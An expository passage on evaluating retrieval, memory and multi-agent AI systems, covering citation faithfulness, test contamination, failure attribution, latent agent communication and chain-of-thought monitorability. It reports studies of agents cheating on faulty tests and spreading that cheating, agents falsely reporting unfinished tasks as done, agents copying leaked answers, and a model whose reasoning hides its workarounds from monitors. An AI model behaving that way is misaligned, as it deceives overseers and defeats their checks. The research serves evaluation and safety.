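Retrieval and memory add text that the user didn't type to a model's input. Retrieval can make a system easier to evaluate, because the document index is separate from the model and an evaluator can score, edit and freeze it. Memory usually makes evaluation harder, because the same question may get a different answer after each session.

### Scoring the search and the answer separately

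A search assistant that gives a wrong answer may have missed the right document or misread it. To find out which, an evaluator needs to know which documents contain the answer. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) pairs 830 questions from BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, with a fixed set of 100,195 documents. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking which documents supported each answer, and found an average of about six per question. Most of the other documents are web pages that look relevant but don't help.

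With the documents fixed, evaluators can keep the model the same and change only the retriever, which is the component that ranks documents for each search. GPT-4.1 got these results:

| What GPT-4.1 had to work with | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No documents | 3.86% |
| A retriever that matches words (BM25) | 14.58% |
| A retriever that compares meanings (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) | 35.42% |
| All the supporting documents, with no need to search | 93.49% |

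GPT-4.1 could nearly always answer once it had the documents, so most of its failures came from the search. Some of them happened because the search tool showed only the first 512 tokens of each document. When GPT-4.1 could also open whole documents, its score with the better retriever rose to 43.61%.

Evaluators can also keep the retriever the same and change the model. With the better retriever, the open model Qwen3-32B answered 10.36% of the questions correctly. Given all the supporting documents, it reached 83.25%, so it is almost as good as GPT-4.1 at answering from documents but much worse at finding them. It made about one search per question, compared with nearly nine for GPT-4.1. A developer who saw only the overall scores might try to improve how the model uses documents, when the main problem was how it searches for them.

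Without documents, GPT-5 answered 26% of the questions and o3 answered 20%, while no other model exceeded 8%. Chen and colleagues suspect that these two models had seen BrowseComp in training.

Scoring a ranked list of results requires a separate retriever. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), an agent explores the same documents by typing commands in a terminal, without an index. An evaluator can log the commands, but there is no ranked list to score.

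### Finding the text that produced an answer

Even if the right document reached the model, the model may not have used it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, test this by removing parts of the input and measuring how much less likely the model becomes to write the same statement. They remove sentences at random many times and fit the results to a simple formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

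Here p is the probability of the original statement, vᵢ is 1 if sentence i stays in the input and 0 if it is removed, and b is a constant. The weight wᵢ estimates how much sentence i contributed. If removing a sentence lowers p from 0.9 to 0.1, its weight is about 4.4. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, since a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 rounds of removal were enough for an input of 98 sentences.

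Removing one sentence at a time would take 98 rounds and could miss sentences that make the same point. If two sentences both say that a tablet causes dizziness, removing only one may change nothing. Each random round keeps about half the sentences, so about a quarter of the rounds remove both.

This method finds the text that led to a statement, whereas an ordinary citation check looks for text that supports it. The difference matters most when the model has misread a sentence, because no document supports the resulting claim. A citation check then finds nothing, but removing text can identify the misread sentence. It can also expose instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. These instructions ranked as the most influential text in more than 95% of the tests.

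Cohen-Wang and colleagues used small models, and their method needs token probabilities, which evaluators often can't get. An evaluator with black-box access can still remove a passage, ask the question many times and count how often the answer changes.

### Citations that support and citations that explain

A citation looks the same whether the model relied on the document or the document just happens to fit the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, therefore set three conditions for a faithful citation: the document was in the model's input, it supports the statement, and it causally affected the statement. Unfaithful citations are similar to reasoning text that misstates how a model reached its answer.

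Researchers tested Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained to answer from documents. They took short phrases that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted each one onto the end of another document, and asked the question again. When the new answer contained the same phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

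This suggests that the model often chose citations by matching words. The model cited the planted text 57% of the time, but researchers had put that text in documents likely to attract a citation, so the share of its ordinary citations that are unfaithful may differ. The rates also come from a single 2024 model, so the test is more useful today than the numbers.

Some systems write the whole answer first, then search for documents to cite. This design rules out faithful citations, because the documents can't show where the answer came from, though they may help a reader check it.

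### What citation audits have found

Most audits check only whether a source supports a claim, which requires nothing more than the answer and the sources. *DeepTRACE* (2025) uses two measures:

- Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the claim.
- Citation thoroughness is the share of all the supporting links between claims and sources that the answer actually cites.

In one paper's example, an answer has seven citations, of which four are correct. The answer could have made ten correct citations to its sources, so its accuracy is 4/7 and its thoroughness is 4/10. An answer with many uncited claims and only one citation, which is correct, could score 100% for accuracy.

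Results differ widely between audits. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two of them. In one, citation accuracy on research tasks ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In the other, which used 100 tasks drawn from users' requests to the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The audits used different tasks and scoring rules, so these figures don't show which set of systems was better.

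Citing an invented source is a more basic failure than citing a real one that doesn't support the claim, and it takes less time to check. *ReportBench* (2025) describes a report by Gemini 2.5 Pro that cited a dead link for a claim about counting bus passengers with image processing. A reader can catch this by clicking the link.

A more accurate model doesn't always give better citations. On BrowseComp-Plus with the better retriever, the open model gpt-oss-120B answered 43% of the questions correctly and Claude Opus 4 answered 36%. But Opus 4 cited 72% of the supporting documents it had found, compared with 56% for gpt-oss-120B. A buyer who needs to check answers might reasonably prefer Opus 4 despite its lower accuracy.

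*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that developers should design research agents so that each key claim links to specific evidence, and that a log of the agent's actions isn't enough. A log may show that an agent opened 40 pages without showing which page a particular sentence came from. Access to the intermediate steps helps evaluators find the source of an error. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) checked sentences from each agent inside three open-source research systems, including text that never reached the final report.

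### How live web search affects tests

An evaluator who tests an agent on the live web can't repeat the test exactly, because pages change and search companies can alter their rankings without telling anyone. The agent may also find the test itself on the web.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three of Perplexity's search agents on well-known question sets. For about 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the agents found a copy of the test with answers on HuggingFace, a site where researchers share data. In one case, an agent discarded its own calculation and used the published answer. When the researchers blocked HuggingFace, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. This changes the overall score by only about half a point, but other sites also host test answers.

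Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked across the whole web and distinguished three kinds of leak. An agent may find a question with its answer, the question alone, or only a sign of the test, such as its name in a web address. They studied medical exams, which many revision sites copy.

Only the answers helped consistently. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent Tongyi Deep Research found a page with the answer for about 24% of the questions. Its provisional answers to these questions were correct 19% of the time just before it found the page and 79% of the time one step later. Comparing the same questions before and after is better than comparing leaked questions with other questions, which may be harder or easier.

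The effect on total scores is less certain. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. But the agent found explicit answers to only three of those questions, and those three could add at most two percentage points. Some of the estimated inflation may therefore come from differences in difficulty.

Leaked answers can make a test useless even when they barely change the score. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 medical licensing questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the test showed very little about its ability to do research. Valyu, an agent that seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers to the same questions. On a different test, with questions drawn from PubMed articles,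 its leakage rate was 78%.

Wang and colleagues could study Tongyi in detail because it exposes every search, page and reasoning step. Commercial agents gave them only the final answer, a summary and a list of pages. A developer that provides the full search record therefore lets evaluators tell whether an agent researched its answer or copied it.

### Fixed documents and fresh questions

A fixed document set prevents most of these problems, because evaluators can rerun the same search and keep the answer key out of the set. But a fixed set is also less realistic. BrowseComp-Plus consists of plain text, so it doesn't test whether an agent can use interactive pages. The students may also have missed some useful documents, so a retriever can lose marks for finding one of them.

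GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google's search service, which is reassuringly between its scores with the two retrievers on the fixed set (55.9% and 70.1%). The size of the set has some effect. For the benchmark's first version, *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) expanded the set to about 9.8 million documents. Qwen3-32B still did better with the retriever that compares meanings, but that retriever's lead over word matching shrank from 6.9 to 1.7 points. The paper's conclusion that the smaller set is adequate may hold for ranking retrievers, but not for measuring the gap between them. Researchers have since built larger versions, and the experiments in *CORE* (2026) include BrowseComp-Plus questions on a fixed set of 553 million documents.

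Freezing the documents doesn't help if the model learned the answers in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that some base models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that weren't in their input. Evaluators can't remove answers from a model's weights as easily as they can block a website.

Questions about recent facts keep agents from relying on memory for a while. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) has 335 questions about facts published in the 90 days before its creation. Without search, every agent answered fewer than 2% of them. With search, the agents scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and their ranking on older tests did not reliably predict their ranking on this one. Scores on the older tests had probably reflected a good deal of recall. But fresh questions lose this advantage as new models train on newer text,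 and an evaluator who runs them on the live web can't repeat the conditions. It makes sense to use a fixed set to locate a fault and fresh questions to estimate how well an agent finds new information.

### Forms of memory

Text memory may consist of notes, files or past conversations. When a conversation grows too long for the model's input, the scaffold may replace it with a summary. A provider can also return the compressed record in encrypted form, so that the customer stores it and sends it back without being able to read it. Other designs could save the model's hidden states, which agents might also pass to one another, or keep training the weights on what the system encounters. These forms differ in what an evaluator can do with them:

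| Form of memory | Inspect | Reset | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable notes | Read the files | Delete or edit single notes | Copy the files |
| Text summary | Read the summary, but see what it left out only if the original survives | Delete it, or rebuild it from the original | Copy the file |
| Encrypted record | Impossible without the key | Start again without it | Copy it, though the copy works only while the provider accepts it |
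| Stored internal states | Decode the numbers, with uncertain results | Delete them, though removing a single fact may be difficult | Copy them for use with the same model |
| Updated weights | Compare the model's behaviour before and after | Restore an earlier version, if someone saved it | Copy the full set of weights, which outsiders usually can't do |

A hospital that uses a rented model could keep readable notes on its own computers and test them without the provider's help. If the model's weights changed after each session instead, the hospital would depend on the provider to save every version.

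### Why history is hard to test

If each of an assistant's 20 stored notes may be present or absent, the assistant has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible starting states. At one minute per state, testing a single question in all of them would take almost two years. Each extra note doubles the number of states, and the order and wording of the notes may matter too. The stored notes correspond to the hidden variable in Freedman's software example, but a tester can't simply list their possible values.

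Evaluators have to choose a sample of memory states to test. They could save the memories of real or simulated users at several points, or remove notes at random and estimate the influence of each one, as ContextCite does with sentences. But adding up the separate influences would miss notes that cause trouble only in combination. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two emails say that one employee will receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. The memory system merges the two amounts into a range for European staff. When a third employee asks what to expect, the assistant promises £20,000, which appears in neither email.

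### Tests with and without memory

Counting an assistant's mistakes over time doesn't show whether memory caused them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email assistant on messages from the period before the American energy company Enron collapsed. Violations such as leaks of private information accumulated whether or not the assistant had a memory, while the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

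One experiment kept the test questions the same and changed only the memory. The researchers fed an assistant the first 200 messages, saved its memory, and asked 40 test questions without letting it store anything new. They did the same after 400 messages, and so on. They also put each question to a copy with no memory, and counted a violation only if that copy behaved safely and the unsafe content came from something the assistant had stored.

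The violation rate generally rose as memories grew. In simulated offices at a medical practice and a university, it reached about 30% to 50% for designs that searched their whole history broadly, but stayed around 10% to 20% for one that kept mainly recent messages. The rise mostly persisted when the messages arrived in random order, so the amount of stored content seems to matter more than its order.

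These rates don't measure how often such assistants fail in practice, because the test used questions that had already caused at least one design to fail. The trend was the same on randomly chosen questions, but the rates were lower. The measure also ignores cases in which memory made an assistant safer, so it can't show the net effect of memory.

Since the scaffold retrieves stored text before the model answers, a monitor can check that text first. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built such a monitor, which caught about 97% of the violations in the medical practice. Judging from its combined score, nearly half of its warnings there were false alarms. That may be acceptable if the assistant responds to a warning by answering without memory.

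Agents with access to a developer's files and passwords showed the same pattern. When the researchers added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless work notes, the agents exposed passwords more often in all seven combinations of model and software. The rates are imprecise because there were only 20 test tasks. For example, GPT-5.4's rates of 10% in one agent system and 30% in another differ by four tasks. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) likewise found that agents in a simulated household behaved less safely when they retrieved more past experiences, even though each experience was harmless.

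Memory can also become wrong when the world changes. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, had agents complete a task with a calendar, a to-do list or an email program, then gave them a similar task. In some runs, the service changed between the tasks without notice. For example, a calendar renamed its participants field from "attendees" to "guests". It still accepted the old name but saved the event with no participants.

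Xu and colleagues tested six models. When the documentation didn't explain what a setting meant, agents with no experience succeeded in 63% of runs, those with valid experience in 100%, and those with out-of-date experience in 23%. An evaluator who tests only new agents would therefore underestimate how well experienced agents do when their experience is still valid and overestimate how well they do when it is out of date.

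Even with complete documentation available, agents with out-of-date experience succeeded in only 26% to 49% of runs, because they copied their earlier call and rarely looked anything up. In 347 of 348 failures, the agent reported that it had finished the task. The failure occurred whether the experience came from conversation histories, memory files, retrieved notes or saved skills. Making agents check the result afterwards helped, but more than doubled the number of model calls.

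How researchers create an agent's memory affects the result. In many studies, they write the agent's history by hand. Xu and colleagues found that if a handwritten history included one step in which the agent checked its work, the agent copied that habit and most of the problem disappeared. Test memories should therefore come from sessions that the agent ran.

Evaluators also need to separate the effects of changing the memory from the effects of changing the model. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) replaces the model after 30 sessions and compares the result with an otherwise matching run that keeps the old model. It also checks that a strong model can answer nearly all the questions when given the full history, so most failures must come from information that the memory lost or failed to supply.

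### The side-effects assistant

Suppose an evaluator freezes the leaflet index and asks the pipeline version of the assistant 500 questions, and the search finds the right passage for 450. In a separate test, the model answers 96% of questions correctly when it has the right passage. If it relied only on those passages, it should get about 432 answers right. If it gets 470 right, the other 38 or so probably came from its weights or from other passages. Removing each cited passage and asking again would show which answers depended on their citations.

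The assistant's job is to look up leaflets, so finding the leaflet doesn't count as contamination here. The test would be contaminated if the index contained the evaluator's questions and answers. The evaluator can search a frozen index for them before the test, but can't search the whole web.

Suppose the company adds memory to the assistant. In March, a user asks about dizziness, and the assistant stores a note that it isn't listed in the leaflet. In June, the manufacturer adds dizziness to the leaflet. A new user gets the right answer, but the returning user may get the outdated one. A test with an empty memory would miss this error, so the evaluator should also test the assistant with memories stored before each update. Shared accounts need a test too, because a note about a mother's heart tablets could affect an answer about her son's medicine.

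The company could avoid the outdated note by storing only facts about the user and looking up facts about drugs every time. To investigate a complaint, it would need copies of both the notes and the index from the day of the answer. The notes are health information, so the company may be unable to share them with an outside evaluator. It could instead create test accounts and run the assistant through several months of simulated conversations, which costs more than writing the notes by hand but gives more realistic results.

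## Experiments on pipelines and groups of agents

An evaluator can test the side-effects assistant one stage at a time because each stage has a job that people understand, such as finding the right leaflet. Other systems divide the work among agents that read and build on one another's output, often in an order that nobody fixed in advance. Dividing the work gives evaluators more places to inspect the system, but the parts can affect one another in ways that testing each part alone doesn't reveal.

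### Supervising the process

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun explain why their research organisation, Ought, favours systems made of understandable steps. Developers usually train a system on outcomes, which means scoring its final results and adjusting everything inside it to raise the score. To supervise the process instead, people divide the task into steps that make sense on their own, and train or check the system on each one. For example, to decide whether to take iron supplements, someone might search for studies, discard those with a high risk of bias, and summarise the rest. A reviewer can check whether a study is biased without knowing whether iron supplements work.

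Supervising a system's process helps most when nobody can observe the outcome in time, as with a forecast of a vaccine's effects over decades. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood the plan and the parts, even though they couldn't rehearse the unfolding in space. Ought also argues that a capable system trained on an outcome score will eventually find ways to raise the score without doing the job, such as tampering with the sensors that measure the outcome.

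A system with named parts can still be hard to evaluate if those parts are trained together. MuZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at expert level, has one network that represents the position, another that predicts the effect of a move and a third that evaluates the result. Training adjusted all three together, so the second network needn't contain a model of the game that a person would recognise. The same could happen to the side-effects assistant if the company trained its search and drafting stages together on users' ratings. The search terms might gradually become a code that retrieves useful passages but that no pharmacist could check.

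Ought expects constant pressure to train all the parts of a system together, because doing so can almost always improve whichever measure the developers have chosen. A commenter on the post doubted that developers would resist that pressure for the sake of clarity, but thought modular designs might survive because a company can reuse a general-purpose part in many products.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports an early Anthropic experiment on whether dividing a question into subquestions makes a model's reasoning more faithful. The researchers gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. One asked whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members, which can be split into a question about each band. The model reasoned in ordinary text,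 wrote subquestions and answers in a single text, or answered each subquestion in a fresh context without the original question.

| Measure | Ordinary chain of thought | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answers that changed when researchers put a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the input contained a misleading cue | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

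Writing subquestions made the model depend more on its written steps, but only answering them in separate contexts made it less vulnerable to misleading cues. For example, a model asked only to count the members of Guster can't follow a hint that isn't in its context. Separating the contexts lowered accuracy by about four points. These figures come from an old model, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the model's age because it controls what information each step receives.

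### When stages depend on one another

Suppose a pipeline has five stages, each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. All five are right in

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77,

or 77% of runs. With ten such stages, the figure falls to 60%. An evaluator who saw only the scores for the parts could easily overestimate the whole.

The stages of a real pipeline are rarely independent. If five stages are each right 95% of the time, all five are right in 95% of runs when they fail on the same difficult questions, but in only 75% when no two fail on the same question. The separate scores can't show where in this range a pipeline falls, so the evaluator also has to run the whole pipeline.

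A stage's score also depends on its input. The drafting stage may do well in a test that supplies the right leaflet and badly when the search stage supplies a leaflet for a drug with a similar name. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper, describes a pipeline whose later stages settled on a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had found any real evidence. Each later stage could have passed a test that supplied good evidence. To catch this problem, evaluators need to test each stage on some of the wrong inputs that earlier stages produce.

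Dependence matters most for stages that check other stages. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors would together miss only 1% if they failed independently. If both use the same language model, they may miss the same errors. Together they would then still miss 10%, and the second checker would only make the pipeline more expensive to run.

A system can be unsafe even when every component works as designed. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points to accidents of this kind, in which several controllers interacted badly. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends retesting any agent after a software update, and notes that updating one agent can fundamentally change how the whole group behaves.

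### How groups of agents fail

A fixed pipeline at least passes work along in a known order. In a group, an agent may consult any of the others, return to an earlier step or ignore a message. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, had six experts study runs from seven such systems and sorted the failures into 14 types, in three groups:

- System design, as when an agent disobeys the task specification, repeats steps or loses the conversation history.
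- Misalignment between agents, as when one ignores another's input or fails to ask for clarification.
- Task verification, as when the agent that should check the result does so only superficially.

Cemri and colleagues improved results by redesigning systems while keeping the same model, so some of these failures come from the design rather than the model. Their list of failures comes from agents that share a workspace. New types appear when each agent has a private state and perhaps a different owner. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) includes cases where an agent never discovers that another agent has the ability it needs. Such failures may also be harder to investigate, because no single company necessarily has the full record.

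### Finding the step that went wrong

A list of failure types doesn't tell a developer which agent to fix after a particular failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could work this out from a log. They define the fault by imagining a correction. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The mistake is decisive if

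Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts as the fault.

Three experts applied this definition to 184 failures from 127 systems, which took them 84 hours, or almost half an hour per log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled those by discussion. The best automatic method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure, using GPT-4o, was right 53.5% of the time, compared with about 21% for guessing. The best method for identifying the step responsible was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy for the step fell almost to zero.

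The same methods were more useful when their results were combined across many failures. In the one system designed by hand, every method correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors. That result could help a developer choose which agent to improve, but someone investigating a single harmful incident couldn't rely on it.

Newer models and better-organised logs have raised these scores. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) grouped consecutive steps by the same agent without changing the text of the log. Claude Sonnet 4 then found the right step in 48.4% of the failures from automatically generated teams, up from 20.6%. Claude Opus 5's score rose only from 46.4% to 48.8%, or three more logs out of 125. Claude Opus 5 reached 55.2% when it could also navigate a map showing what each agent had received,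 produced and passed on.

On the hand-designed system, whose logs are much longer, the same method found the right step only 29.3% of the time, no better than the best earlier methods. Bakish and colleagues also report that 84% of Opus 5's answers for the generated teams fell within three steps of the right one, a wide margin for logs with at most ten steps.

A log's contents matter as well as its arrangement. Zhang and colleagues' logs show each agent's output but not its full input. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes at least 21% of the failures impossible to attribute reliably. They collected 220 new failures with complete records, then hid parts of them. A model that could search the log found the faulty step 17% of the time with outputs alone, and 30% of the time when it also had the inputs and a description of the system. Letting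 the model rerun the system from a suspect step raised this to 33%. Developers can make faults easier to find by saving exactly what each agent received, although the model still missed the faulty step in most failures even with a complete record.

### When experts disagree about the fault

Failures are hard to diagnose partly because a single failure may have more than one correct explanation. Suppose the side-effects assistant's draft contradicts a leaflet, and the final check lets it through. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the draft is at fault because it contains the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the answer. Chen and colleagues would blame the check, because the system could still have recovered and the check was meant to catch such errors. Both explanations are useful, but a benchmark that accepts only one will mark the other wrong.

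In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently labelled every step of 289 logs. They disagreed about which steps caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another thought it reasonable to start by writing code. *Rethinking Failure Attribution* also reports that models asked several times gave a range of explanations that matched the experts' views well, and it attributes the earlier poor results to benchmarks that accept only one answer. This is probably part of the explanation, but accepting more answers also makes it easier to match one. Investigators could similarly use several reviewers and rank the suspect steps by how many reviewers chose each.

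Researchers can avoid the disagreement by creating the fault themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a benchmark made by inserting one error into each of many successful runs and keeping the runs that then fail. This produced 12,326 failures with known causes. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that inserting an error can leave traces that reveal where it is. In one of the systems in the benchmark, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the inserted error. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning, whatever its content, found the error 99.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1, which read the runs.

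Xu and Gao then trained two small models on the correct labels. Both scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error. Such a model would score very well on the benchmark but mislead a developer who used it on a real failure.

On a second benchmark, which mixes inserted errors with natural ones, GPT-4.1 and a simple classifier that looked only at the words in the current step both scored 50.3%. On the natural failures alone, GPT-4.1 scored 54.5% and the classifier scored 20.0%. Developers should therefore judge these tools mainly on natural failures and compare them with simple rules. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends reporting how much a method improves on guessing from a step's position.

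### Behaviour that appears only in groups

Finding the faulty agent helps less when that agent would have behaved well on its own. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,211 failed runs in which agents exchanged answers over several rounds. Many of the failures appeared only after the agents had seen one another's responses. For instance, agents sometimes agreed too early or dropped a correct answer because most of the others disagreed.

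Misbehaviour can spread in the same way. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so the agent could pass every test only by cheating. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete as specified.

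Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout, so an evaluator who tested the model alone would have badly underestimated how often it cheats in a team.

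The label explains much of the effect. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced the share of agents who copied the cheat from 96% to 68%. But agents also learned a working method from the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. A cheat can therefore still spread after a system catches it if it stays in the shared record.

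Some of this cheating doesn't require a group. The team instructions said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and weren't given the sentence. In many of the other experiments, Vaid planted the record, so an agent only had to read a file. Evaluators can therefore test a single agent for this weakness if they know what to put in its input. Predicting what a group will put there is harder and requires running the group.

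Vaid tested 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating seems to depend heavily on the task.

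Behavior also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. These results don't show which company's models are safer in groups, because Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and in a study by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the rates may not carry over to other work.

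Exposure can also affect what an agent does later. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty. The rate was 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap nearly disappeared. Starting a new conversation for each task may therefore limit the spread of cheating, and gives evaluators a known starting point.

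### Agents that exchange internal states

Evaluators could trace these cheats because the agents shared readable code. Agents can also communicate without text. Each layer of a transformer stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token, and uses them when processing later tokens. These lists form the KV cache, a kind of working memory that one model can pass to another.

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, left two language models unchanged and trained a small network to translate the first model's cache into a form the second can use and merge it with the second model's own cache. This raised average accuracy by about 3.1% to 5.4% compared with exchanging text, and was 2.5 times as fast. With one pair of very small models, the text version took about 1.6 seconds per question, mostly because the first model had to write 80 tokens of analysis. In the cache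 version, the first model wrote nothing and each question took under half a second.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a design that also removes the text in which each agent reasons. In one version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in sequence. Each reasons in hidden states, as Coconut does, then passes its cache to the next agent, and only the solver writes text. The design needs no extra training. Zou and colleagues report up to 14.6% higher accuracy than text-based teams and single models, with 70.8% to 83.7% fewer output tokens and answers about four times as fast.

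The savings are more consistent than the gains in accuracy. On a set of easy science questions, one 8-billion-parameter model scored 98.8% using 490 tokens with LatentMAS, compared with 99.1% using 2,085 tokens with text. The experiments in both papers used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they don't show how much a leading model would gain.

Zou and colleagues call the transfer lossless because the next agent responds as it would if it had received the previous agent's output directly. But an evaluator loses most of the evidence. If the solver gives a wrong answer, the evaluator can't tell from the logs whether the plan was bad, the critic missed the problem, or the refiner ignored a good objection. If the first three agents take 80 steps each, the system can perform more than 200 passes in a row before it writes any readable text.

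Testing the stages separately also becomes harder. In a text pipeline, an evaluator can write a correct plan by hand, give it to the solver and see whether the answer improves. Nobody can write a cache by hand, so the evaluator has to run a model to generate one. An evaluator with white-box access could still save the caches and swap in one from a successful run.

A developer could require each agent to write a summary as well as pass on its cache. That would give up some of the speed, and the evaluator would still have to test whether the summary matched what the next agent used.

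## Measurements of released models

The experiments on single design choices mostly used small or old models. The most detailed evidence on how monitorability changes from one leading model to the next concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's tests and safeguards, compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was more likely to respect security and safety restrictions, but its reasoning text contained substantially less information that monitors could use.

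### What the three monitors recorded

OpenAI used the tests and the corrected scoring method of Guan and colleagues, plus three newer tests, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. In ordinary conditions, where OpenAI did nothing to change what Astra revealed to the monitors, it got these results:

| Monitor | What it read besides the input | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|---|
| CoT-only | The reasoning text | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
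| Action-only | Tool calls, their results and the final output | Higher |
| Full-context | All of these | Lower at most lengths, including the very longest |

Monitors that could read the reasoning still did much better than the one that saw only actions, so the improvement in the action-only score didn't make up for the loss.

Most of the fall in the CoT-only score came from Astra writing less. At medium reasoning effort, its chains of thought were much shorter than Sol's, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad runs when the reasoning is long and 50% when it is short. If Sol reasons at length in 80% of its bad runs and Astra in only 40%, the monitor catches 82% of Sol's bad runs and 66% of Astra's, even though reasoning of the same length is equally informative from either model.

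OpenAI therefore also compared the two models at matching lengths. In three tests, including the programming tasks that a model can complete only by cheating, the gap largely closed when both models wrote at length. A developer could recover this part of the loss by accepting the monitorability tax of longer reasoning.

The gap remained in two other tests, one about destructive actions and one in which a patient suggests a diagnosis. The patient's guess shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning looked like an independent case for them. Longer reasoning doesn't solve this problem, because a monitor can read every step without detecting that the guess mattered.

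Astra's wording also made cheating harder to spot. In the impossible programming tasks, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a constraint, whereas Astra often described its workaround as an ordinary way of dividing code into modules. When both models wrote only briefly, the monitor did worse with Astra. OpenAI doesn't treat this as proof of deliberate concealment, and much of the difference came from the monitor's threshold for classifying text as suspicious.

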